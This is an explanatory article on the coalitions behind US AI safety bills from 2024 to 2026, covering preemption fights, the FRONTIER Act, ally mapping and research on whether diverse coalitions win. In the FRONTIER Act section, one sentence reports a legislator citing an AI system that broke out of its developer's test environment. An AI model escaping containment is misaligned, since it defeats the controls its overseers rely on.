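# Coalitions behind AI safety legislation: who joins, who leaves, and what they change in the bills

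## What is a coalition behind an AI bill?

A coalition behind an AI bill is a group of organisations and lawmakers who work to pass the same measure, often for different reasons. In the United States, supporters of AI safety laws worry most that a very capable AI model might help an amateur build a weapon of mass destruction, or carry out a huge cyberattack. Few voters or interest groups organise around that danger, so these supporters depend heavily on coalitions. They have looked for allies among parents, churches, trade unions, musicians and defence experts, who bring votes and credibility but also have their own demands.

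California, New York and Illinois have each passed a fairly modest AI safety law. The laws apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Bills usually define these companies by computing power, spending or revenue. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), a legal researcher's case for a federal version, describes the requirements the state laws share: a company must publish a document explaining how it assesses and handles catastrophic risks, release a summary of each new model's abilities and limits, and report serious incidents such as the theft of a model. Illinois also requires outside audits. A company can comply with little effort. By Bullock's account, Elon Musk's xAI met the California requirement with a bare-bones document written in general terms.

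### What allies do for a bill

Most of a coalition's work is ordinary advocacy. Allies testify at hearings, where a paediatrician or a retired general may persuade legislators that an AI researcher would not. They collect names for sign-on letters, which are joint letters to lawmakers with public lists of signatories. Their lobbyists count votes and meet undecided legislators. In California, an outside group can become a bill's sponsoring organisation, formally backing the bill and helping to draft and promote it, while a legislator remains the author.

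Allies also bargain over the text. The consumer group Public Knowledge opposed a federal draft in June 2026 and told its sponsors why. It later endorsed the rewritten bill, the FRONTIER Act. In a release, *ICYMI*, Lori Trahan's office welcomed the endorsement as help in the effort to "broaden the coalition". Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had introduced the bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and two more members from each party. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Obernolte's office, suggests that the sponsors' reasons differed. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, liked that the bill spared small companies, while Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had just broken out of its developer's test environment.

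A governor needs political cover from a coalition. Signing a bill that a large local industry opposes is easier when the governor can point to respected supporters, and vetoing it is harder when those supporters will complain in public. Political cover is not always enough. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on extreme risks from AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

To become law, a bill in Congress needs support at several points. A committee must approve it, party leaders must bring it to the floor (a vote of the whole chamber), the other chamber must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Committee approval does not guarantee a floor vote. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. *AI panic sparks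 rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) notes that most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate. Without those 60 votes, a minority can hold up a bill by prolonging debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Budget bills passed under a special procedure called reconciliation are exempt from this rule, so lawmakers try to attach other measures to them. State legislatures mostly pass ordinary bills by simple majority, and the governor then signs or vetoes them.

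### Preemption

AI laws have been much easier to pass in the states than in Congress. In 2025 every state considered AI bills and 38 adopted some, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). As of June 2026, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, included only one enacted federal law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without the subject's consent. Many companies would rather follow one federal rule than many state ones, and have asked Congress to preempt state laws, which means overriding them with a federal law on the same subject.

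Congress has preempted state laws on many technologies. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) found that it usually did so to keep conflicting state rules from fragmenting a national industry, to stop one state from setting policy for everyone, or to use federal expertise. They also found that Congress normally replaces the state laws it removes with a federal rule. In the late 1980s, for example, food manufacturers feared conflicting state labelling laws, while state officials feared weak federal rules and distant enforcement. Congress responded with strict national rules that the states could enforce but not change.

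A moratorium goes further. It is a ban for a set period, and in AI policy it has meant a federal ban on states making or enforcing AI laws. The version the House passed in 2025 would have lasted ten years and replaced state laws with almost nothing. Bullock (2025), in *AI Federalism*, contrasts it with the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which kept states from regulating airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left in place their laws on damaged luggage, airport zoning and pilots' licences.

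People who want AI regulated disagree about preemption because they would lose different laws to it. Someone concerned only with catastrophic risk might gladly give up the three state frontier laws for federal audits, since the Commerce Department can write and enforce detailed rules for auditors in a way that Illinois cannot. A child-safety advocate may get nothing from that exchange. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Public Knowledge opposed, had strong provisions on frontier models but none on child safety. It would still have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model for three years. Bullock argued that courts would almost certainly read those words to cover a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and might read them to cover state laws on children's chatbots.

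Bullock expected most AI safety advocates, and child-safety advocates too, to support a narrower preemption clause, or at least stop opposing it, if it affected only the existing frontier laws. This has proved partly right. In July 2026 the sponsors narrowed the clause to the catastrophic risks that the federal rules themselves cover, and Public Knowledge came to accept it. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, still objected to the preemption.

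The same people also disagree about timing. Supporters of the state frontier laws meant them as first steps, and a three-year ban would block the stronger laws that more capable models might make politically possible in 2027 or 2028. Others fear that no federal system will be ready when one is urgently needed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which were not designed for the purpose, to make the AI company Anthropic withdraw a model, and Bullock took this as proof that Congress should act soon. Some conservatives reject preemption on principle. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

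People still disagree about how serious the conflicts between state AI laws are. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins thought the feared chaos had not arrived, because the 107 AI laws that 41 states had passed the year before mostly covered narrow matters such as deepfakes in political advertising. States have since passed more frontier AI laws, but the disclosure rules in them are nearly identical, so frontier developers' complaint about conflicting duties looks weak for now. It would be stronger if other states wrote audit rules that differed from those of Illinois. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a panel on December 2, 2026, at which a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate still took competing positions.

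### Blocking a bill and enacting one

A blocking coalition is made up of groups that agree only on stopping a measure. An enacting coalition, whose members support the same text and work to pass it, is much harder to hold together.

Suppose a senator proposes to ban states from regulating AI for five years. A parents' association would lose a state law on chatbots for children, a singers' guild would lose a law against voice cloning, and an AI safety group would lose an audit law. A governor simply resents interference from Washington. All four lobby against the proposal without needing to agree on what AI law should look like, and it fails.

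A year later the safety group drafts a federal bill that requires audits of frontier developers, and asks the other three for help. The parents would like the bill to include age checks. The singers' core demand is payment when companies train models on their recordings, and they will leave the coalition without it. The governor's red line is preemption, so he or she will oppose any bill that overrides state law, but two senators whose votes the bill needs insist on it. Each change that wins one supporter now threatens to lose another. The bill's opponents can also offer the parents a side deal, promising a carve-out (an exemption for child-safety laws) if the association stops asking for audits. The parents might reasonably accept.

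In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Fourteen months later, Senate negotiators who wanted a federal safety law still disagreed about how far it should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

The Trump administration has also treated possible members of a blocking coalition differently. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that in the spring of 2026 the administration's pressure led Tennessee legislators to gut a bill on frontier models, while it let states go ahead with chatbot bills that protected children. Stateside's *Federal AI Preemption vs. State Reality* recounts that the White House blueprint of March 20 asked Congress to preempt burdensome state laws but listed protecting children and respecting intellectual property among its principles.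 Terms like these give child-safety groups and artists less reason to fight preemption, whether or not anyone meant to split the opposition.

### Why advocates concerned with catastrophic risk need partners

The harm that these advocates fear most has not happened, so it has left no bereaved families to testify and no ruined industry, and voters respond more readily to what they can see. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judged that AI had not decided people's votes in the November 2026 elections except in certain local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures to restrict data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Child-safety laws also have what Bullock calls "politically potent constituencies", and a frontier bill that threatens those laws makes enemies who could endanger its passage.

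Partners in the states also give advocates leverage in Congress. Fu and Phillips-Robins found that Congress is most likely to regulate when an industry fears a growing number of state rules more than any single federal rule. Carmakers opposed California's exhaust limits in the early 1960s and called for national standards only after New York, Pennsylvania and other states began to consider their own limits. On that reasoning, a coalition that passes a law in California or Illinois changes what AI companies will accept from Congress.

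Alarm about AI can lead some legislators to support bills without any coalition. Trahan wrote that she came to support a federal bill because of the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. In September, after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that their own products could threaten human existence, Solender counted several new efforts across party lines. But Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, signalled that the chamber would not act on AI before the election, and President Trump called the fear of AI destroying humanity a hoax. The warnings led to bills and letters, but there was no floor vote that month on a frontier safety law.

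Five families of ally turn up again and again:

- Child-safety groups want limits on how chatbots may behave with minors, and have already won laws in several states.
- Populist and religious conservatives distrust the large technology companies, and many of them also defend the right of states to make their own rules.
- Labor unions want to protect jobs and to restrict what employers may do to workers with AI.
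- Artists and copyright holders want a say, and payment, when developers train models on their work.
- National-security hawks worry about what a hostile government could do with advanced AI, and tend to favour export controls and government testing of models.

### The main fights, 2024 to 2026

Fights over AI bills have moved back and forth between the states and Washington, and the next will take place in a Congress controlled by Democrats. They won both houses in November 2026, as *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported the next morning. They plan to introduce many bills on AI and data centres from January, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (AsiaOne, 2026). They will still need Republican support, because Trump can veto bills and Democrats may not have enough Senate seats to end a filibuster.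 Hashim, writing before all the results were in, thought they might reach 56, four short of the number required.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | Governor Newsom vetoes California's SB 1047 |
| May 2025 | The House passes a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws inside a budget bill |
| July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium |
| September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law on frontier developers |
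| November 2025 | Republicans try to add preemption to the annual defence bill, without success |
| December 2025 | New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act on frontier developers |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws |
| Spring 2026 | Tennessee legislators gut a frontier bill under White House pressure |
| By June 2026 | Illinois legislators pass a frontier law with outside audits |
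| June 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan release the draft Great American AI Act |
| July 2026 | They introduce a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act |
| September 2026 | Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal press for a vote on federal testing of AI systems |
| November 2026 | Democrats win control of both houses of Congress |
| December 2026 | Preemption remains unsettled as Democrats prepare to take over in January |

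## How do advocates map possible allies?

Before asking anyone to support a bill, advocates usually list everyone with an interest in it, record what each wants and how much influence each has, and decide whom to approach first. Campaigners call this stakeholder mapping or power mapping. Much of it is routine work with public documents, but guessing what a group would give up is hard because few groups announce that in advance.

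### Building the map

A useful map starts from one bill and one decision. Many people care about AI, but only a few can sway the undecided members of a particular committee. In *Understanding stakeholders and political networks*, a guide for diplomats and aid workers, Piron and Mwamba (2026) suggest cutting the list to the 20 or 30 actors who matter most, and asking who is missing before settling it. They also list people inside one institution separately, because a minister and the ministry's civil servants may want different things. In Congress, that would mean separate entries for a senator, the senator's technology adviser and the committee staff.

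Advocates then collect public positions. Sign-on letters and hearing testimony are the easiest to find. In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill that lists its registered supporters and opponents. Federal lobbying disclosures are less helpful because they show which bills a lobbyist worked on but not which side the client took. Advocates also collect their opponents' letters. Americans for Prosperity (2026), a free-market advocacy group, published a coalition letter in January asking Congress for temporary preemption of state AI laws, and its signers are likely to make counter-offers.

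Each group gets a row in a table, with entries like these:

| Entry | What the mapper records | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Support, opposition or neutrality on a named bill, with the date | Letters, testimony, bill analyses |
| Core demand | The one thing the group most wants | What it asks for when it writes alone |
| Red line | The provision that would make it an opponent | Letters opposing a bill unless the author amends it; past withdrawals of support |
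| Importance to the target | Which undecided lawmakers listen to it, and why | Membership by district, past endorsements |
| Resources | Money, members, expertise, press attention, access | Public accounts, earlier campaigns |
| Side deal | The cheapest offer that would satisfy this group alone | Opponents' drafts and statements |
| Confidence | High, medium or low | Whether independent sources agree |

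A group's importance as an ally depends on which lawmaker a campaign is trying to persuade. Commons Social Change Library's *Power Mapping and Analysis*, a guide for campaigners, suggests asking which communities a decision-maker identifies with and how the issue affects voters in their constituency. When Americans for Responsible Innovation and its partners fought the preemption clause in the Great American AI Act, they gathered thousands of petitions from voters in Massachusetts, Representative Lori Trahan's state. In an earlier fight over the annual defence bill, the group's *280 State Lawmakers Urge Opposition to AI Law Preemption in the NDAA* broke the signers down as 176 Democrats, 103 Republicans and one independent, from 43 states. Republicans controlled Congress at the time, so the Republican signatures probably mattered more.

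Next the mapper compares the demands in pairs. A bill can easily require both audits of frontier developers and warnings on children's chatbots, but other demands conflict. Gage's *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, describes a split among groups that all want technology companies to answer for harm to children. Fairplay, Encode and Design It For Us want companies to check users' ages. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology regard such checks as an identity checkpoint for the whole internet, and the Center even signed a letter against age checks with Americans for Prosperity. A sponsor who adds age checks to a bill gains some of these groups and loses others.

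Last, advocates record any side deal that could draw the ally away, such as a promise to spare state child-safety laws. They can then write the same protection into their own bill or ask the ally to promise not to settle separately.

Published guides also help advocates draw the map. Piron and Mwamba place actors on a grid by their influence and their interest in solving the problem. The grid has a flaw for legislative work, because it puts a determined opponent on the "low interest" side, next to people who have never heard of the bill. *The stakeholder influence tool*, from the United Nations Development Programme, avoids this by recording an actor's position (support, resistance or neutrality) separately from its influence. *Power Mapping Tools* (2023), a worksheet from the National Education Association, a large American teachers' union, treats opponents as movable. It has users ask how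 to keep an opponent neutral and how to avoid provoking one who might otherwise have stayed out.

Piron and Mwamba draw lines between actors to show who has access to whom, which a grid cannot do. They note each line's direction and strength, whether it is growing or fading, how easily it could break, and how good the evidence for it is. In their invented example, an agriculture minister blocks a reform, and the drawing shows that his power rests on the president's protection. The president's advisers have no formal say over farming, but they can reach the president without going through the minister. A drawing of the Senate would put the majority leader in the middle, since the leader largely controls which bills reach the floor, and might show that a home-state donor or a former aide is a better route to the leader than an open letter. Piron and Mwamba tell users to treat all of these maps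 as hypotheses and keep revising them.

### The letter of September 16, 2026

On September 16, 2026, while senators were negotiating a federal AI framework, 20 organisations wrote to the chamber's Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Five individuals also signed, among them Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who wrote the RAISE Act. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), makes three demands:

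- The government, rather than AI companies, should set binding safety standards for advanced AI.
- Independent evaluators should audit advanced models, and companies should have no choice in the matter.
- Federal law should be a floor, leaving states free to add stricter rules.

The signers fall roughly into six categories. Some could fit more than one (Encode AI also campaigns on child safety), and the category for Humans in Control is a guess based on its name.

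| Family | Signers |
|---|---|
| AI safety (8) | The Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode AI, FAR.AI, Future of Life Institute, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| Consumer protection and oversight of technology companies (4) | Consumer Reports, Public Citizen, Public Knowledge, The Tech Oversight Project |
| Democratic and economic reform (4) | Common Cause, Demand Progress Action, Economic Security Project Action, Issue One |
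| Children and young people online (2) | Common Sense Media, Design It For Us |
| Conservative family policy (1) | Institute for Family Studies |
| Veterans (1) | CommonDefense.us |

Most of the outside support came from consumer and reform groups. AI safety advocates court child-safety groups and conservatives much harder, but the two together supplied only three signatories. No labor union, artists' group or organisation of national-security hawks signed. CommonDefense.us, which did sign, represents progressive veterans.

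Listing the missing groups as opponents would be a mistake. A group may stay off a letter because nobody asked it, its board could not meet in time, or it prefers to write its own. It may be bargaining privately with the senators and not want to annoy them. The wording can also put groups off. The signers warned of "catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", and a union might agree with all three demands but not want its name under that phrase. There is some direct evidence about unions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress*, a release from that summer's fight over the Great American AI Act, mentions that union leaders had joined a press conference on the dangers of preempting state AI laws. Those leaders were apparently willing to appear with AI safety advocates on the third demand, but the letter does not show what they thought of the other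 two.

In February, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others had urged the Senate not to preempt state AI laws. At least ten of the September organisations signed that earlier letter too. So did ParentsSOS and several foundations that bereaved parents had named after their children, none of which signed in September. Preemption could have taken away state protections the parents already had. The September signers were asking for a federal system to control frontier models, and mentioned rules on children's chatbots only among other measures that "deserve Congress's attention". The parents may not have been interested, or nobody may have approached them. Either way, an advocate mapping allies would mark Common Sense Media and Design It For Us as the signers most likely to be drawn away by a side deal, because chatbot rules without audits would give them much of what they campaign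 for.

A joint letter also doesn't reliably show what each signer would refuse to accept. It records what everyone was willing to ask for, and individual signers may settle for less. The signers of this letter called their three demands the minimum they would expect from a federal framework, yet Public Knowledge has endorsed the FRONTIER Act despite its preemption clause.

### Turning statements into a network

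Once a mapper has dozens of letters and transcripts, reading them one by one stops working. Discourse network analysis is a systematic alternative. Leifeld (2017), in *Discourse Network Analysis*, breaks each public statement into four parts: who made it, which proposal it concerns, whether the speaker was for or against, and the date. Two groups have a tie if they took the same side on the same proposal, and the tie grows heavier with each further match. If S(a) is the set of proposals that group a supports and R(a) the set it rejects, the weight of the tie between groups a and b is

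|S(a) ∩ S(b)| + |R(a) ∩ R(b)|

where the bars mean "the number of items in". Leifeld counts each stance only once in a period, because the number of times a group repeats itself in the news depends partly on how often journalists call. Software can then look for clusters of groups with similar opinions.

The September letter alone can't show which signers are likelier to leave, because it gives each of the 190 pairs of signers a tie of exactly three, one for each demand. Adding other documents helps. On state law, Encode AI then has a tie to ParentsSOS, which signed in February, and none to Americans for Prosperity, which wanted preemption. But it also has no tie to a union that has published nothing. To separate the opponent from the silent union, Leifeld builds a second network, of conflict, that links two groups only if one supported a proposal that the other rejected. Americans for Prosperity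 appears in this network, but the union does not.

The results depend on what the mapper chooses to code. Leifeld points out that analysts who record only the arguments for and against a single measure will find two camps almost by design. Coding several policy instruments allows for more camps. In AI politics, coding groups as for or against regulation would put Fairplay and the Electronic Frontier Foundation on the same side, while coding their positions on age checks would put them on opposite sides.

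### Why groups ally

A map of possible allies shows who agrees with whom. To predict whether those allies will stay together, advocates also need some idea of why they agreed, and political scientists and economists have offered quite different explanations.

Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed the advocacy coalition framework in the 1980s. In this framework, a coalition is a group of people who share beliefs about a policy field and coordinate what they do (Weible and Nohrstedt, *The advocacy coalition framework*, 2012). *Coalitions, coordination, and contestation* (Wesche, Dütschke and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of belief. Deep core beliefs are basic values that apply to every subject, such as how far the state should interfere in family life. Policy core beliefs concern one field, for example that government should control the development of dangerous AI. Secondary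 beliefs are about means, such as who should carry out an audit or how large a company must be before the law applies to it.

Sabatier and his collaborators expected coalitions to form around the middle layer, the policy core. They expected allies to concede secondary points before policy core ones, and coalitions in a major dispute to keep much the same members for a decade or so. On this view, the Institute for Family Studies and Common Cause can work together for years without agreeing about the family or the state, provided both really believe that government should set the rules for AI. The theory is harder to apply when a clause belongs to different layers for different people. An AI safety group may treat preemption as a detail to trade, while a conservative who believes in states' rights cannot.

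Fear also holds coalitions together. The framework includes the "devil shift", a tendency to exaggerate opponents' power and malice. This makes allies more willing to cooperate, but it presumably also distorts their maps, so entries on an opponent's strength need more checking than most.

Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed evidence on whether coalitions are stable, with members staying in some studies and defecting in others. Wesche and colleagues narrowed more than 700 articles to 45 for close reading and concluded that shared beliefs still matter, but so do trust and access to resources.

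New policy fields fit the theory least well. In *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025) surveyed organisations involved in three young Swiss debates: 22 on fracking, 47 on food waste and 37 on antibiotic resistance. They grouped the organisations once by priorities, such as public health or economic efficiency, and again by the measures they favoured, and the two sets of groups hardly matched. In the fracking debate, six organisations differed from the rest in their green priorities, and four others in opposing a ban. Organisations also worked with others they disagreed with. On antibiotics, five farming, meat, pharmacy and veterinary groups rejected market-based measures that the rest accepted, but they reported 24 per cent of all possible working ties with that majority, while members of the majority reported only 16 per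 cent of the possible ties with one another.

AI legislation probably resembles these cases more than a field like water policy, which people have debated for decades. If so, many current alliances are what Ingold and colleagues call "coalitions of convenience", built around a particular policy instrument such as an audit or a ban on preemption. But the Swiss samples were small, and the surveys covered each debate at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether such alliances become more durable.

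The American economist Bruce Yandle paid less attention to belief. When he joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations in 1976, he expected companies to fight costly rules, but found that some were afraid of losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, profited from a day without competition. The two groups could support the same laws without ever meeting.

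Advocates can look for possible allies by asking who would profit from each rule. A firm that audits AI models would gain customers if audits became compulsory. A large frontier developer might welcome rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. According to Gage, investors and companies opposed to regulation already hear the word "safety" as a disguise for rules written to suit incumbents. But profiting from a rule does not prove a material motive, and many groups have both moral and material motives. A musician who objects to a company copying her voice, for example, has a moral complaint and has also lost a fee. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle later called the bootleggers and Baptists theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a paper by another economist with government experience, adds that which moral arguments succeed can change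 a great deal from one administration to the next.

The theories differ most usefully in their predictions about side deals. Allies who share a policy belief should refuse an offer that helps only themselves, while a group that joined for its own benefit should accept such an offer if it is good enough.

### The six-faction map

Kate Gage, who directs the Higher Ground Institute, has published a much broader map covering all of AI politics. The edition of November 6, Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, divides it into six factions:

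- The Tech Right expects AI to bring abundance and wants one federal law in place of state laws.
- AI Safety fears catastrophe and wants binding rules for frontier developers.
- AI Ethics is concerned with harms such as bias and discrimination.
- AI Populists care mostly about who controls the technology.
- MAGA Populists are Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies and, increasingly, data centres.
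- Pragmatists work on the text of bills and stay out of campaigns.

Gage describes each faction's beliefs, funders, policy positions and internal quarrels. Her evidence is best on election spending, where she uses federal filings collected by the publication Transformer and news reports of the results. Only three of the factions spent substantial amounts in the 2026 elections, so there is little such evidence about the rest. Gage warns that positions shift quickly and asks readers for corrections.

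The guide is most helpful in showing how groups use the same word differently. AI Safety advocates use "accountability" to mean testing models, while AI Populists use it to mean antitrust cases and subpoenas. Two groups could sign a letter demanding accountability and not discover that they disagree until somebody drafts the bill.

Gage's six categories are less useful as a list of possible allies, because the organisations that advocates approach do not divide neatly into factions. Gage's earlier edition shows this for labor. The building trades want construction jobs at data centres, two unions of teachers and professors fund a campaign group critical of the AI industry, and the actors' and screenwriters' unions are fighting separately over consent and pay for training data. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, has not brought them to a single position, which may be another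 reason no union signed in September. Gage also defines AI Populists by their answer to "who has power?" and the other five categories by their answer to "what is AI?", so one organisation can easily belong to two.

Other writers divide the field differently. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* finds three camps among conservatives, including religious and populist Skeptics. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, sorts people by worldview and begins the story with a mailing list of technological optimists in about 1995. An advocate trying to win over Republican senators would get more from the American Conservative article than from Gage, but would still need a table with a row for each organisation.

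### Testing an alliance and its influence

An alliance is durable if its members keep the common position across several fights, even when someone offers them a side deal. The ten organisations that opposed preemption in both February and September have begun to meet this standard, but signing a letter takes little effort. Nobody can tell whether they would refuse a side deal until an opponent offers a tempting one. An organisation can also change its position without defecting. The concession that won over Public Knowledge, for example, applied to everyone.

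Coalitions like to take credit for changes to a bill, so their influence needs a separate test. A group shaped a clause if dated records show that it asked for the change beforehand and other explanations are weaker. A researcher compares successive versions of the bill to find when the clause changed, then looks for earlier letters or testimony in which the group asked for that change. The researcher also considers whether other groups asked for the same thing, the sponsor had already planned it, or a governor insisted on it.

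The narrowing of federal preemption in July 2026 meets only part of the test for crediting Public Knowledge with the change. The group objected in June, before the change, but more than 200 state lawmakers and Americans for Responsible Innovation also objected to the same clause, so it is hard to credit any one of them. The case for a particular group is stronger when it alone asked for the change, when the new text copies its wording, or when the sponsor names it as the reason. The test will still miss some real influence, since a company or union with regular access to a legislator's office can make its demand in a conversation that leaves no dated record.

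## Do diverse coalitions win more often?

Diverse coalitions seem to win somewhat more often than narrow ones, but the advantage depends on the issue. Researchers usually call a coalition diverse when its members represent different industries, causes or types of organisation. They compare coalitions after the fact because they can't test the same bill with two different sets of supporters.

Working in a coalition does not by itself guarantee that a group gets the policy it wants. In *Power to the Partner*, Dwidar (2022) cites four works published between 1993 and 2006 that found either no link or a negative link between coalitions and policy outcomes, and five later works that found a positive link. The later researchers also paid more attention to what kind of coalition was lobbying.

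### Findings from legislatures and agencies

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examines whether 122 coalitions got the policies they wanted when they lobbied on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Diverse coalitions did significantly better than less diverse ones on issues that attracted a lot of lobbying, but did worse on issues that attracted little. Junk argues that policymakers worry more about broad support when many groups are watching, and that strong competition gives unlike partners a reason to overcome their differences. When there is little lobbying, the partners still have trouble working together but gain less from it.

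Lorenz (2017), in *Prioritized Interests*, studied 4,757 bills introduced in the US Congress between 2005 and 2014. Success meant only that a committee marked up the bill (met to amend it) or sent it to the floor, which happened to about 29 per cent of the bills. Lorenz counted how many different industries and causes supported each bill and subtracted the number that opposed it. Three drug companies count as one on this measure, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a consumer group count as three.

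Lorenz compared bills whose supporters were one standard deviation below average in diversity with bills one standard deviation above, a gap of about 18 industries or causes. The more diverse support was associated with a 9.3 percentage point higher chance of committee action, other things being equal. A two-standard-deviation increase in the number of supporting organisations, about 43, was associated with a 10.8 point lower chance. Campaign contributions made almost no difference. Baumgartner and colleagues similarly found in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) that a group's resources were a poor guide to whether it won.

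Lorenz's coefficients roughly suggest that when a bill's supporters already outnumber its opponents, adding an organisation from an industry or cause already in the coalition lowers the odds of committee action by about 1 per cent. Adding one from a new industry or cause raises the odds by about 2 per cent. By those estimates, the 20 organisations that wrote to Senate leaders in September 2026 would have gained more from a first labor union than from a ninth AI safety group, though the gain would have been tiny.

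Diversity mattered more for the majority party's bills, and when different parties controlled Congress and the White House. Lorenz's explanation is that committee chairs have little time and want to spend it on bills that can survive later votes, so they treat varied support as a sign that a bill can do so. That sign is most useful when a bill's chances are real but uncertain. Lorenz found no reliable link for the minority party's bills, which rarely advance.

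Federal agencies respond to diverse coalitions too. They must consider written comments on their draft rules before issuing final ones. In *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, Dwidar (2021) analysed jointly signed comments on nearly 350 rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured the recommendations of coalitions that mixed types of organisation, but not those of bipartisan or business-dominated coalitions. The bipartisan result should concern advocates who expect joint support from left and right to impress any audience, although unelected officials may care less about bipartisanship than members of Congress do.

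A companion article, *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar 2021), studied lobbying by groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. When these groups lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, a coalition's diversity and money predicted influence, but working in a coalition did not in itself. Money therefore seems to matter more here than in the committees Lorenz studied.

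Dwidar found diverse coalitions more influential on rules that few people were following, the opposite of Junk's result. They studied different institutions, so both may be right. An official drafting an obscure rule may badly need the knowledge of a mixed group of organisations, but a politician has little reason to care how broad the support is on an obscure issue.

Agreement matters as well as variety. Haeder and Yackee (*Influence and the Administrative Process*, 2015) examined more than 1,500 regulations reviewed by the White House budget office. They expected lobbying to work best when groups agreed, and found that lobbying was associated with changes to the rules. According to a summary in Dodyk (*Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, 2024), Nelson and Yackee (2012) found that coalitions lobbying agencies were influential when they showed consensus and had members who could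 supply technical information.

### Why an unlikely ally might help

Robin Phinney's *Strange Bedfellows* (2017), a book on the fights over American welfare reform in the 1990s, gives the fullest account of how diversity might help a coalition win. According to Lorenz's summary, unlike partners combine different skills and contacts, and policymakers find their joint message more credible because it comes from different kinds of groups and because such a coalition is hard to keep together. Phinney's cases explain how these coalitions form, but Lorenz points out that they cannot show whether diversity makes a side more likely to win.

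Some invented numbers illustrate the argument about credibility. Suppose a legislator thinks a bill on AI audits has a 50 per cent chance of being workable. An AI safety group would endorse 95 per cent of workable audit bills and 80 per cent of unworkable ones, so its support raises the legislator's estimate only to 54 per cent. A free-market group that dislikes regulation would endorse 30 per cent of workable bills and 5 per cent of unworkable ones. Its support raises the estimate to 86 per cent because it rarely endorses an unworkable bill.

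An ally's endorsement is good evidence of a bill's merits only if the ally is judging the bill itself. When a sponsor wins a group over with a carve-out, the group's endorsement mostly shows that it likes the carve-out. Similarly, an endorsement from a firm that would profit from the law, which Bruce Yandle would call a "bootlegger", mostly shows that the firm expects to profit.

Legislators may rely on such clues because they are busy. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* (2013) proposes that they and their staff save effort by judging a coalition's credibility instead of examining its claims. But only about 11 per cent of the lobbyists whom Baumgartner and colleagues interviewed made arguments based on who else supported or opposed a bill.

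Legislators listen to groups that matter to their own re-election, so a coalition with many kinds of member can also reach more of them. It can make a difficult vote easier to defend, too. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Lorenz notes that opponents of the 2017 Republican bill to replace the Affordable Care Act represented a much wider range of interests than its supporters. He suggests that this gave cover to the few Republican senators who helped to defeat it. The Republican tax bill of the same year had more organisations against it than for it, but its supporters were more varied, and it passed. Perhaps, though, Republicans simply wanted tax cuts more than they wanted to replace the Affordable Care Act.

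### Sharing information or hiding it

Different kinds of partners also know different things. An auditor can say whether a test of an AI model is practical, and a union can say how employers would use the results. Most research assumes that a coalition passes this knowledge on. Dodyk disputes the assumption with a mathematical model in which two groups can each pay for a study of whether a proposal is any good.

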